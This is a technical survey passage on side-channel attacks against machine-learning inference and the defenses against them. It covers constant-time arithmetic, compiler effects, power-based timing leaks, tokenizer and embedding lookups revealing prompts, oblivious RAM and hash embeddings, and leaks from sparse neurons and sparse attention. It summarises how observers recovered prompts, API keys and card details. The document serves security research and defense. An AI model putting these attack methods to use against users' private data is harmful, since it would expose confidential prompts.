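In *Manifest for RISC-V Constant Time Floating-Point Operations*, FPRox (2026) proposes two extensions that would guarantee constant timing for floating-point operations. One would cover operations on single numbers and the other operations on vectors, so a manufacturer could offer either. FPRox argues that this is easier than it used to be, since many designs now process subnormals at full speed and use a fixed-length pipeline for multiply-and-add operations. Cryptographers avoid floating-point arithmetic because they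 think it is unsafe, so nobody needs a guarantee and manufacturers don't offer one. A demonstration that fixed timing is feasible could change this.

FPRox made the proposal for cryptography, especially the signature scheme Falcon, which uses floating-point numbers. It is not a position of the RISC-V groups that discussed the idea, and it leaves open which operations to include. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, who chairs RISC-V's cryptography group but was writing in a personal capacity, had earlier considered only addition, subtraction and multiplication realistic. Those three operations would be enough for a network's matrix multiplications and, with Newton's method, for most of its other computations.

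### Activation functions in a fixed number of cycles

On small devices, researchers have made activation functions take the same time for every input. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) had already recovered both the weights and the inputs of networks on microcontrollers from timing and power measurements. One earlier defense inserted random delays, but *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who first collects reference timings can still tell activation functions apart.

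Their own method removes the variation. It replaces the exponential function with a fraction of two polynomials, known as a Padé approximation. For tanh, the formula is

tanh(x) ≈ x · (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

Computing tanh this way takes the same additions, multiplications and single division for every x. The program builds the other functions from tanh, for example computing sigmoid as ½ + ½ tanh(x/2).

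The approximation becomes less accurate farther from zero. At x = 1 it gives 0.76159416, which matches tanh to eight decimal places. At x = 5 the error is about 0.0001. For large x the formula grows like x/28, so at x = 500 it gives about 18, while the true value is almost 1. The program therefore replaces the result with the limiting value beyond a threshold.

To choose between the two candidates without a branch, the program turns the comparison with the threshold into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros. It combines the mask with one candidate and the inverted mask with the other, bit by bit, so only the right candidate remains. Dummy arithmetic and a little padding make the functions take the same number of cycles.

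On an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all took exactly 88 cycles for every input that Tyvodar and colleagues tested. When they added GELU and Swish, all five functions took 108 cycles for inputs between −500 and 500. The approximated functions were faster than the standard math library and kept high numerical accuracy. ReLU slows down the most, since it otherwise needs little more than a comparison. The functions need to take the same time as each other only if the type of activation function is secret. If the network's architecture is public, each function can have its own fixed time.

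The tests did not include infinities or invalid numbers. The method also relies on a division that takes constant time on this microcontroller but may not on a larger processor. If it doesn't, a programmer would have to replace the division, for instance with Newton's method.

### Compilers

Tyvodar and colleagues wrote their functions in C++ and had to check the compiled code. For ReLU, an ordinary conditional expression compiled into code with regular timing. The same style failed for the other functions, so they used explicit masks. The masks remained intact at three levels of optimization, but the researchers warn that whole-program optimization could undo them.

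Pornin (2025) argues in *Constant-Time Code* that such failures will become more common. One example is a function in BearSSL, a cryptographic library, that overwrites one array with another if a secret number is not zero. To hide this condition from the compiler, the programmer computed a mask with a sequence of bit operations instead of writing "if x is not zero". This worked in about 2015, but a 2024 version of the Clang compiler detected that the sequence was a comparison with zero and that the function's loop either copied everything or did nothing. It replaced the loop with a branch that calls the standard copying function only when the secret is not zero.

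The compiler worked correctly, since compilers are meant to produce fast code with the same output. Pornin wrote a more obscure version of the mask, using the fact that z⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5 unless z is a multiple of 5. This version works against the same compiler for now, but Pornin expects future versions of the compiler to defeat it.

Writing machine instructions by hand avoids the compiler, but Pornin does not consider this a lasting solution. Modern processors translate instructions into an internal form before executing them, and Pornin expects this translation to include more and more shortcuts that depend on the data. Programmers cannot inspect the translated instructions. A real solution would need timing guarantees at every level from the programming language to the circuits, and Pornin thinks the industry is unlikely to cooperate on them.

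The evidence that compilers break constant timing is stronger than the evidence that processors do. Schneider and colleagues found the compiler problem in several cryptographic libraries, while the claim about processors' internal translation is largely a forecast. Intel has also committed to its timing mode for listed instructions, including on future processors. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues call Pornin's paper the pessimist case and answer that there is hope if processor designers, compiler writers and programmers work together.

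Jasmin is a programming language for cryptography. Programmers mark each input as public or secret, and a checker rejects the program if a secret affects a branch or a memory address. A mathematical proof shows that the compiler preserves this property in the machine code. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues added a rule that only instructions on Intel's list of instructions with data-independent timing may operate on secrets.

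Of 44 existing implementations in Jasmin's cryptographic library, 19 already met the new rule. Fixing the others added less than 1% to the running time of most of the fast versions, which use vector instructions. Code that relied on rotation slowed down much more, because programmers had to replace rotation with two shifts and a logical "or". A simple version of the cipher ChaCha20 became 66% slower.

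This approach is hard to apply to neural networks. Jasmin is close to machine language, while inference libraries contain large amounts of ordinary C++. More fundamentally, no floating-point multiplication is on the list, so a checker with the new rule would have to reject any that involves a secret value and could accept only networks that use integers throughout.

Other tools examine finished machine code, so they also catch leaks that a compiler introduced. *Sound* tools find every leak of the kind they look for but often raise false alarms, because they simplify the program to analyze it. *SCOUT-CT* (Maier, Pasche and colleagues, 2026) tracks where its analysis loses precision. If a warning involves no such loss, the leak is real unless the code never runs. On test programs that included real cryptographic software, the tool found all 98 leaks and confirmed 97 automatically.

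The checks on inference libraries described in the previous section covered only particular images and functions. A sound tool could rule out secret-dependent branches and addresses for all inputs, but it would still have to assume that each instruction takes a fixed time.

### Power and clock speed

A program that always takes the same number of cycles can still vary in running time, because the length of a cycle changes. Transistors use energy when they switch, so the power a chip draws depends partly on the bits it processes. When the chip reaches its power or temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed. Three billion cycles take 1 second at 3 gigahertz and about 1.03 seconds at 2.9. The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 used this effect to recover cryptographic keys by timing a server's replies. Intel excludes differences due to power and temperature from its timing guarantee.

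Matrix multiplication on graphics processors shows the same dependence. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) changed the values in the matrices but not their sizes, and found that power use varied by almost 40%. In *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, Horace He (2024) found that matrices of zeros multiplied faster than random ones, because random values made the chip draw more power, which slowed it down. Both used artificial patterns such as zeros or sorted numbers. Two ordinary prompts pass through the same weights and probably differ much less, so these results do not show that anyone could tell the prompts apart.

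Changes in power can also reveal what a program has recently done. Intel's newer server processors contain a matrix multiplication unit that partly powers down when idle and takes longer to respond afterwards. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to identify which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen, with 100% accuracy. It also determined with 81% accuracy whether a text was in a transformer's training data. The delay depends on when the program uses the unit, not on the numbers it multiplies, so a network that performs the same multiplications on the same schedule for every input would not leak in this way.

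A customer who times replies over a network can in principle detect a change in clock speed, but a single slow division, at perhaps 20 billionths of a second, would be lost in the noise. A program on the same machine can observe more. *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that readings from the built-in power, temperature and frequency sensors of graphics processors and Arm chips depend on the data being processed. It also showed that code on a web page could use such effects to infer pixels from another site, without physical access to the device.

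Locking the clock at a speed the chip can sustain for any data stops differences in power draw from affecting running time, but it lowers peak performance. The power draw itself still varies with the data. Measuring it directly, or measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, requires physical access, which a cloud operator has because it owns the machine.

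## How can tokenizer and embedding lookups be hidden?

A language model's tokenizer and embedding layer use tables to look up incoming text, and its detokenizer uses a table to turn the model's output numbers back into text. In all three lookups, the secret determines the address, so anyone who learns which entry the program read knows the word. This leak is far more direct than the one from branches in an image classifier.

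### How a tokenizer gives away a word

Most current language models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with the word "BPE" in a short sentence. The tokenizer splits the sentence into words and marks the space before each with an underscore, which gives "_BPE". It then uses a vocabulary table, which holds each token's number, and a merge table, which lists the pairs of neighboring tokens that may be joined, each with a rank. The tokenizer joins the pair with the lowest rank and repeats this until no listed pairs remain.

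| Step | Word so far | New entries the program looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into characters | _ · B · P · E | vocabulary: _, B, P, E | four token numbers |
| First pass | _ · B · P · E | merges: _+B (rank 426), B+P, P+E (rank 1687) | joins _ and B |
| Second pass | _B · P · E | merges: _B+P | joins P and E |
| Third pass | _B · PE | merges: _B+PE | finds no pair and stops |

The word "_BPE" becomes two tokens, "_B" and "PE". An observer sees only addresses, but the tables are public and stay in the same place while the server runs, so each address corresponds to a known entry. The first step reveals the four characters. The merge lookups indirectly reveal which pair the program joined, because it looks up "_B" with "P" only if it has just joined "_" and "B". Since the merge rules are deterministic, the observer can apply them to the characters and get the same tokens as the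 model.

### What observers have recovered

Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity on average from an Intel confidential virtual machine running llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. To find a string, llama.cpp computes which of several thousand buckets it belongs to and searches that bucket one entry at a time. For "Hello", it reads the entry for "PAINT", which shares the bucket, then the entry for "Hello", and stops, so the last entry it reads is the token. The host first had to locate the 128,256 entries of Llama 3.2 in memory, which took about six hours. The result stayed valid until the program restarted.

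After that, the host needed to observe each prompt only once. It perfectly recovered 287 of 500 one-sentence questions with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. It also obtained the complete credit card details from 79.2% of 500 invented personal profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. Users would hardly notice the delay, since tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 for Gemma 3. The virtual machine had a single processor core, and a busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once would probably produce traces that are harder to read. Running the model on a graphics processor would not protect the prompts, because the tokenizer usually stays on the main processor.

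Programs without the host's privileges have recovered text by observing lookups in the embedding table. Two studies from 2025 relied on the model file being in memory that the observer's program could also read. The program timed its own reads to tell which rows the model had just used.

Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, watched a model that ran on a graphics processor. They suspect that its embedding lookups were visible from the main processor because the two share Nvidia's unified memory. Rows stay in the cache only briefly, so the observer could watch only about 200 rows at a time, from a vocabulary of up to 128,000 tokens, before missing too many lookups. In a single run, this recovered up to 40% of the tokens of English text and 80 to 90% of an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. The key was easier to recover because its random hexadecimal digits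 break into a fairly small set of tokens. Both rates depend strongly on which rows the observer watches.

The attack in *I Know What You Said* covered the whole embedding table and ran on a desktop computer against five models with about 3 to 10 billion parameters. After fine-tuned language models cleaned up the traces, the recovered answers had an average character similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and the recovered prompts 82.7%. Long prompts were much harder to recover because their tokens came out in shuffled order, and similarity fell to about a third at around 200 tokens. The attack worked on all ten of the programs tested for running models when the model ran on the main processor, and on nine when it used a graphics processor. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers library, did the embedding lookup on the graphics processor, where the observer could not see it.

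Even then, the answer has to be converted to text, normally on the main processor. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, observed this step from a program that shared a processor core with the model. Unlike the 2025 attacks, theirs did not need the table to be in shared memory. Many tokens left similar patterns in the cache, so the researchers grouped the patterns and trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of groups. They tested Phi-3-mini (32,000-token vocabulary) and Llama 3 (128,000 tokens) on a laptop and a desktop with two common tokenizer libraries.

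Another language model classified 57 to 87% of the reconstructed general chat answers and 60 to 93% of the medical ones as having the same meaning as the originals, depending on the setup. Llama 3's answers were harder to reconstruct than Phi-3-mini's, probably because more of Llama 3's tokens share each pattern.

These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in real use. The judge accepted a reconstruction that replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with cyanobacteria and fungi, apparently because the symptoms listed after them were correct. The researchers also recorded the patterns token by token and combined them to match existing texts. When they attacked the software agent OpenClaw running live with Phi-3-mini, they recovered the meaning of the answer's opening in 30% of cases, compared with 62% in the equivalent lab test. On a newer Intel processor, the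 lab rate for openings was 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3.

### Why one shuffle is not enough

A simple defense is to store the table in a secret order. Hugging Face's tokenizer library already does something similar by arranging its tables differently each time it starts. But the order then stays fixed while the program runs, so a token leaves the same trace every time, and an observer who can send prompts to the model can learn which trace belongs to which token. On the laptop, Weiss and colleagues needed about 250 prompts and six minutes to learn enough for a success rate above 55%. Restarting the program or reshuffling the table now and then forces the observer to start over, which makes the attack harder but does not remove the leak.

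Other measures block particular observers. The user can stop the detokenization attack by turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core. This can reduce performance by 25 to 35%, and a host can still use its other methods. The host tracks a virtual machine's memory pages by blocking access to them, so Hornetz and colleagues suggest changes to Intel's design, such as letting the virtual machine forbid this blocking.

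The program can remove the leak itself by reading the whole table for each lookup, by repeatedly moving the entries around, or by computing the result without a table.

### Scanning the whole table

To fetch row t from an embedding table with n = 128,000 rows of 1,024 numbers each, the program reads every row in order, as in the protected version of AES. It compares each row's index with t and uses a mask or conditional move to keep only the matching row.

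An embedding lookup is mathematically equivalent to multiplying the table by a list of n numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in position t. Ordinary programs skip the zeros and read only row t, which creates the leak. The scan processes every row, including those multiplied by 0.

The program reads all n rows to look up one token. In the example, it reads 131 million numbers, or about half a gigabyte at four bytes per number, to obtain 1,024 of them. For a 256-token prompt, it would read about 134 gigabytes if it scanned separately for each token. It can look up several tokens in one pass, but it still has to compare each token's ID with every row's index.

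### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM, or ORAM, reads only a small part of the table at most lookups. *Path ORAM*, a standard version, keeps the rows in a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for Z rows, typically four. The program assigns every row to a random leaf and stores it somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A *position map* records the leaves, and a small buffer called the *stash* holds rows that temporarily do not fit in the tree. To fetch a row, the program does the following:

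1. It looks up the row's leaf in the position map.
2. It reads every bucket on the path from the root to that leaf and takes out the row.
3. It assigns the row to a new random leaf.
4. It writes the path back, placing each row as deep as its own leaf allows.

The observer sees a random path at each access. If the program needs the same row again, it reads a new path independent of the previous one.

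The tree has about log₂ n + 1 levels, so one access moves 2Z(log₂ n + 1) rows. For 128,000 rows, log₂ n is about 17, so with Z = 4 an access moves 2 × 4 × 18 = 144 rows, 72 read and 72 written. The scan reads almost 900 times as many rows.

In an enclave, lookups in the position map have to be oblivious too, so the program stores the map in a smaller ORAM, and that ORAM's own map in an even smaller one. With 16 positions per block, 128,000 positions fill 8,000 blocks. The positions of those blocks fill only 500 blocks, few enough to scan. These extra levels make the total work grow with (log n)². The program also has to scan the stash at every access. A variant called *Circuit ORAM* reads two additional paths but needs a much smaller stash, and it is usually faster in enclaves.

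*Square-root ORAM* uses a flat list instead of a tree. It stores the n rows and √n dummy rows in a secret random order, with a stash that has room for √n rows. An access works as follows:

1. The program scans the stash for the row.
2. If the row is not there, the program reads it from its place in the list. If it is there, the program reads the next unused dummy instead.
3. It puts the row in the stash.
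4. After √n accesses, it empties the stash and reshuffles the whole list.

The program never reads the same location twice between reshuffles, so the locations it reads look random. It can compute each row's location from a secret key, without a position map.

For 128,000 rows, √n is about 358, so each access requires a scan of 358 rows and one read. Reshuffling takes most of the work, because the program has to sort the list obliviously. This takes on the order of n(log₂ n)² steps, or about 37 million here (128,000 × 17²). Spread over 358 accesses, that is about 103,000 steps each, which is close to the work of scanning the whole table. The reshuffle also happens all at once, so one request has to wait for it to finish.

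### Computing the row instead of reading it

*Deep hash embedding* replaces the table with a small neural network. Researchers developed it to save memory in recommendation systems. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, used it to avoid secret-dependent lookups. For a token with number x, the program:

1. computes k hash values yᵢ = ((aᵢx + bᵢ) mod pᵢ) mod m, where "mod" means the remainder after division, the constants aᵢ, bᵢ and pᵢ are different for each i, and m is one million;
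2. scales each value to lie between −1 and 1;
3. passes the k values through a few dense layers, whose output is the embedding.

For example, let x = 42, a = 7, b = 3, p = 101 and m = 10. Then 7 × 42 + 3 = 297, which leaves a remainder of 95 when divided by 101, and 95 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. Rescaling the range 0 to 9 to the range −1 to 1 turns 5 into about 0.11. The other sets of constants give the remaining k − 1 values. Together, the k values identify the token, and the dense layers learn to turn them into a useful vector.

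All tokens go through the same operations at the same addresses. Since the divisors are fixed and public, a program can compute the remainders with multiplications instead of variable-time division.

The amount of computation grows with k² and does not depend directly on the number of rows, although a larger vocabulary may need a larger network to remain accurate. For GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers, Umar and colleagues used k = 2,048 and four layers. The first three layers take k² multiplications each, and the last takes half as many because it has only 1,024 outputs, for a total of 3.5k², or about 14.7 million, per token. The table below applies the same network to the example of 128,000 rows.

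| Method | Cost per token | For 128,000 rows of 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 1 row | 1,024 numbers read |
| Scan | n rows | 131 million numbers read |
| Path ORAM | 2Z(log₂ n + 1) rows, plus the position map | about 147,000 numbers moved, plus the map |
| Square-root ORAM | √n + 1 rows, plus about √n(log₂ n)² sorting steps | about 368,000 numbers read, plus 103,000 sorting steps |
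| Deep hash embedding | about 3.5k² multiplications with four layers | about 14.7 million multiplications |

By this count, Path ORAM does far less work than the hash network. But each ORAM access rearranges the tree, so the program has to process a prompt's tokens one at a time. The hash network can process them all together in a few large matrix multiplications, which processors do efficiently.

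### How the methods compare in practice

Umar and colleagues measured all of these methods except square-root ORAM in an SGX enclave. They began with recommendation models, which predict things like whether a user will click on an advertisement. These models look up facts about the user and the item in dozens of tables, some with millions of rows. ORAM made embedding lookups about 40 times slower on average for the recommendation models, and about 200 times slower for a language model with a 256-token prompt.

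On the larger of two advertising datasets, a batch of 32 predictions took 2.0 milliseconds without protection, 39.9 milliseconds with Circuit ORAM and 45 seconds with scans. The fastest protected version, which scanned the small tables and used hash networks for the large ones, took 17.5 milliseconds and matched the original model's accuracy of 80.96%. It also reduced the model from 12 gigabytes to 36 megabytes, because tables made up most of the original.

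In a language model, embedding takes up only a small part of the running time, so even a 200-fold slowdown has a limited effect overall. These are the times for GPT-2 medium with 256-token prompts, in milliseconds:

| Method | First token, one prompt | Each later token, one prompt | First token, 12 prompts together | Each later token, 12 prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup | 183.7 | 37.2 | 3,114 | 117.6 |
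| Scan | 534.7 | 57.1 | 7,982 | 139.6 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 41,205 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 3,980 | 126.9 |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 | 3,243 | 118.9 |

The hash network has the clearest advantage in prefill, when many tokens need embeddings at once. Circuit ORAM is slightly faster when the model generates a single answer, one token at a time. Over a whole request with a 128-token answer, the hash network added 2 to 5% to the unprotected time, while Circuit ORAM added up to 12%. The hash network uses 56 megabytes, compared with 514 megabytes for the ORAM version of the table.

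Scans and ORAM return the original rows, so they leave the model's answers unchanged. A hash network only approximates those rows, so the model has to adapt. GPT-2 fine-tuned with a hash network reached a perplexity of 15.0, compared with 14.6 when fine-tuned with its original table. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Getting this close required fine-tuning the entire model, not only the embedding layer.

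This is a small loss, but GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and the researchers did not test a larger language model. Fine-tuning all the weights of a very large one would be expensive. A service may also be able to avoid the problem by keeping the embedding table in the memory inside a protected graphics processor's package, where Lee and colleagues assume the host cannot observe accesses. Only the tokenizer and detokenizer would then still need protection from the host.

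### An oblivious tokenizer

A hash network is not suitable for the tokenizer because the tokenizer has to return exact token numbers. The tokenizer is also poorly suited to a graphics processor, where Lee and colleagues found that it ran 632 times slower because each merge depends on the previous one and different words take different branches. The remaining option is to use ORAM on the main processor.

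Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary table in an oblivious map, which lets a program look up strings through an ORAM. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token. They considered this acceptable for short prompts because the model takes much longer. The map needs entries of a fixed size, and making them smaller excludes some tokens. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 tokens from the vocabulary, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia articles.

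Long prompts are more difficult because byte-pair encoding needs many lookups per token, about 15 for Llama 3.1. A prompt of 100,000 words requires about 1.8 million lookups. When Lee and colleagues built a tuned tree ORAM into a complete tokenizer, the tokenizer ran 19.3 times slower than the ordinary one. The time to first token was 3.1 times as long on average, and up to 5.1 times. Plain square-root ORAM made the tokenizer 114 times slower, or 3.6 times slower without the reshuffling.

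Their system, OTRO, therefore keeps square-root ORAM and moves the reshuffling out of the way. It does this with three changes:

- **Copies.** The tokenizer only reads its tables, so the server can keep many identical copies, each in its own secret order. When one copy has served its quota of lookups, the next takes over while the first reshuffles in the background. The time of the switch depends only on the number of lookups.
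- **A larger stash.** For Llama 3.1, the vocabulary and merge tables together have about 408,000 entries, so the standard stash would hold 639. OTRO's stash holds 16,000, which makes reshuffles 25 times rarer. Scanning it takes about 2 microseconds per lookup.
- **Overlap.** The server splits the prompt into chunks. While the graphics processor runs prefill on one chunk, the main processor tokenizes the next and reshuffles the used copies.

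Without the overlap, the server would need enough copies for the longest prompt. At 17.7 lookups per word and 16,000 lookups per copy, a 100,000-word prompt would use about 111 copies. With the overlap, 29 copies are enough for Llama 3.1. During prefill, the server uses about 24 copies per second and can reshuffle 28 per second.

The researchers also combined the two tables so that an observer cannot tell a vocabulary lookup from a merge lookup. They disabled the cache of recent merges and the option to skip merging when a whole word is already in the vocabulary, because both make the trace depend on the text. The tokenizer still produces the same tokens.

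OTRO was tested in an Intel confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. For 2,000-word prompts, it took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as the unprotected system to produce the first token with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The slowdown disappeared as prompts grew longer, and at 100,000 words OTRO was 2.4% faster than the unprotected system with Llama and Qwen, and 4.1% faster with Gemma.

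The comparison somewhat favors OTRO because the unprotected system tokenized the whole prompt before starting prefill, when it could have overlapped the two steps as well. Tokenization takes about 4 to 10% of the unprotected system's time to first token, so compared with an unprotected system that overlaps the steps, obliviousness probably adds a few percent to that time for long prompts.

The method stops working with the smaller Gemma 3 4B because its fast prefill would use up 48 copies per second, and the server can reshuffle fewer than 14. Its time to first token remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even for prompts above 16,000 words.

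Short prompts have the largest relative slowdown, but the added wait is small. At 2,000 words, the wait was about 260 milliseconds, compared with 126 for unprotected Llama. Lee and colleagues did not test shorter prompts, although many chat messages are only a sentence or two. They also tested Llama with many simultaneous requests of 4,000 to 16,000 words. The number of requests the server could handle stayed within 2% of the number without protection. The 99th-percentile time to first token rose by 3 to 4% at the highest load and by 13 to 28% at the lowest, where there was less queueing to mask the extra work.

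The detokenizer is easier to protect because it makes only one lookup per output token. A tree ORAM kept the time between tokens within 1% of the original and used 50 to 68 megabytes of memory. The tokenizer's copies take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes, and up to 2.9 during reshuffling. A tree ORAM for the tokenizer would need at most about 220 megabytes, so OTRO uses more memory to gain speed.

### What the lookups still reveal

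OTRO does not hide the prompt's length in bytes. The number of lookups is also visible, and it depends mostly on the length but partly on the content. To hide the dependence on content, OTRO adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600.

Lee and colleagues estimated how well an observer could identify a prompt from a known list of 20,000 real chat prompts. On average, the length alone left as much uncertainty as a choice among about 46 equally likely prompts. The exact number of lookups reduced this to about three, and the dummy lookups raised it back to 46. For prompts over 500 bytes, the length alone left only about two candidates. OTRO therefore hides newly written text much better than it hides which of several known documents a user submitted. Rounding the lengths up to a few fixed sizes would help hide the choice of document.

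These figures do not include another leak. OTRO hides the table lookups, but the code that merges the pieces of a word still uses an ordinary buffer, whose accesses can reveal the word's length and how many tokens it becomes. The prompt's total length does not reveal the length of each word, though the researchers argue that it already gives this information away. A sequence of word lengths would narrow down a sentence much further than the total would. The researchers leave a fully oblivious merging procedure to future work, and their guarantee also excludes instruction timing.

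### Tokenizing on the user's device

A simpler way to protect the tokenizer from the cloud operator is to run it on the user's device. The device tokenizes the prompt, sends the token numbers over an encrypted connection, and turns the numbers in the answer back into text. Umar and colleagues assume this arrangement, so they protect only the embedding table. This arrangement is often practical because even companies that keep their models secret tend to publish their tokenizers so that customers can count tokens and estimate costs.

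If the device sends every token ID in the same number of bytes, the message size reveals how many tokens the prompt has but not how long each one is. The server must still protect its embedding lookups, either with one of the methods above or by keeping the table in a protected graphics processor. Other programs on the user's device may still be able to observe the tokenizer, as the attacks on locally run models suggest, but a user who trusts their own computer more than the cloud is still better off tokenizing locally.

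The arrangement works best for plain chat. If the server adds search results or the output of other software to the prompt, that text also needs tokenizing, and sending it to the user's device first would add a delay. Many services also read the model's answer on the server, for example to filter it or to detect requests to run a program. These services would still need an oblivious tokenizer or detokenizer for the text they handle on the server.

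## Can a model skip inactive neurons without revealing which?

In each layer of a language model, the feed-forward stage applies an activation function between two matrix multiplications. If the activation function is ReLU, most of the numbers that enter the second multiplication are zero. A program can save time by not reading the weights that these zeros would multiply, but then the memory it reads depends on the token.

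### What a zero saves

Write h₁, h₂, … hₙ for the outputs of the activation function, one per neuron, and w₁, w₂, … wₙ for the columns of the second matrix. The stage outputs

h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

If hₖ is zero, column wₖ contributes nothing, so the program can skip it and still get exactly the same result.

Jo and colleagues found that in models with ReLU or a close variant, the average neuron was active for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. OPT-6.7b, the sparsest model they tested, has 16,384 neurons per layer, and each neuron's column of weights is 8 kilobytes. If 1.5% of the neurons are active, processing a token uses about 240 columns, or 2 megabytes of weights instead of 134.

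Skipping the unused columns of the second matrix reduces OPT-6.7b's total computation by 32%, because that matrix holds about a third of the weights in each layer. Some systems also predict which neurons will be active so they can skip parts of the first matrix, and these have run up to twice as fast.

Other activation functions, such as SwiGLU, rarely produce exact zeros. Developers can still create sparsity by replacing the function with ReLU and retraining the model, or by treating the smallest outputs as zero.

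A tiny layer shows how the skipped columns identify a token. Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, a and b, and the layer's four neurons compute a − b, b − a, a + b and −a − b before ReLU.

| Token | Vector (a, b) | Neurons after ReLU | Columns read |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | (2, 1) | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 1 and 3 |
| cough | (1, 2) | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 2 and 3 |
| rash | (−2, 1) | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 2 and 4 |
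| asthma | (1, −2) | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 4 |

Every token has its own pair of columns, and anyone who has the weights can compute this table in advance. Making ReLU branch-free, as PRIVADO does, would not help, because the leak occurs afterwards, when the program selects which weights to read. In a real model, the vector also contains information from earlier tokens, so the same word can activate somewhat different neurons in different sentences.

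### Rebuilding text from neuron activity

Jo and colleagues tested how much a malicious host could learn from which neurons a model skips. They ran five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on the CPU of an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine, using PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons. They assumed that the service already hid its embedding lookups and that the host could not send prompts to the model.

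The host could tell which neurons were active by observing accesses to 4-kilobyte memory pages, because one neuron's column usually fills at least one page. It could not tell how strongly each neuron was active. The researchers later matched these records against the patterns their own copy of the model produced for likely next tokens.

Watching about 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to rebuild both prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95 for every model and dataset tested, including medical and legal texts. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1. Watching the neurons slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2%, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

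In principle, 15 neurons could distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the smallest vocabulary tested, but only if each neuron were active for half of all tokens, independently of the others. A neuron that is active for 1.5% of tokens provides only about 0.11 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for one active half the time. This is probably why OPT-6.7b required at least 80 neurons, while about 30 were enough for the other models. The host can therefore compensate for greater sparsity by watching more neurons.

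With fewer neurons, the mistakes tended to be plausible. In one example from OPT-6.7b with 40 neurons, the reconstruction changed "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001" and got the rest of the text right. The model's predictions help fill in ordinary words but are less useful for a date.

The attack assumes that the host has the weights of the base model, as it would if the service used a public one. Private fine-tuning gave little protection. With 200 neurons, the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five fine-tuned models, and with 400 it scored 0.91 on OPT-6.7b. But the fine-tuning was light and changed only the attention stages, so more extensive retraining might hide more. Keeping the whole model secret would make the attack harder, but a host that could send prompts could record the patterns for known text instead.

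Two of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, use activation functions that rarely produce zeros. The researchers made them sparse by discarding the smallest half of the activations in each layer. A service that runs these models without discarding activations skips no neurons, so it does not have this leak.

Moving part of the work to a graphics processor did not reliably stop the attack. When the half of the neurons that were most often active ran there, hidden from the host, the attack still needed 50 neurons to recover text perfectly from three models. It reached 0.90 for Nemotron-3-8B with 400 neurons but only 0.03 for OPT-6.7b, whose most informative neurons were also its most often active. Running the entire model on a protected graphics processor would hide these page accesses. But very sparse models often run more efficiently on the main processor, which is the main reason to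 put them there.

Jo and colleagues also suggest storing the columns in a secret random order and encrypting the model file. This should add little overhead, although they did not measure it. But a host that can send its own prompts can still learn the patterns, as it can with a tokenizer table that is shuffled only once.

### Sparse attention

A model can also skip work in the attention stage. For each new token, ordinary attention uses the stored keys and values (the KV cache) of every earlier token, which becomes slow in long texts. *Sparse attention* first estimates which earlier tokens matter, then reads only those, for example the top 10%. This choice depends on the meaning of the text and determines which parts of the KV cache the program reads.

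*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied what this reveals to another user's program on the same graphics processor. The program has no special privileges and cannot read the model's memory, but it can detect which pages the model has been using by timing its own memory accesses. Each page holds the data of several tokens, so the observer gets a coarse version of the attention pattern.

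The test service placed the same public instructions before every private question. The observer watched which parts of these instructions the model attended to, and they differed between a question about asthma and an otherwise identical question about obesity. The observer could see roughly how often the model used each page during prefill, and which pages it used for each new token during decode.

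Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on such patterns for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of sparse attention, using medical, financial and legal questions. On average, the classifiers correctly identified 90.9% of the question's attributes and recovered 87.3% of the answer's tokens. Accuracy varied widely by attribute. The classifiers identified the illness, from 60 options, in 80.5 to 98.8% of cases, and the blood type, from eight options, in 55.2 to 99.8%.

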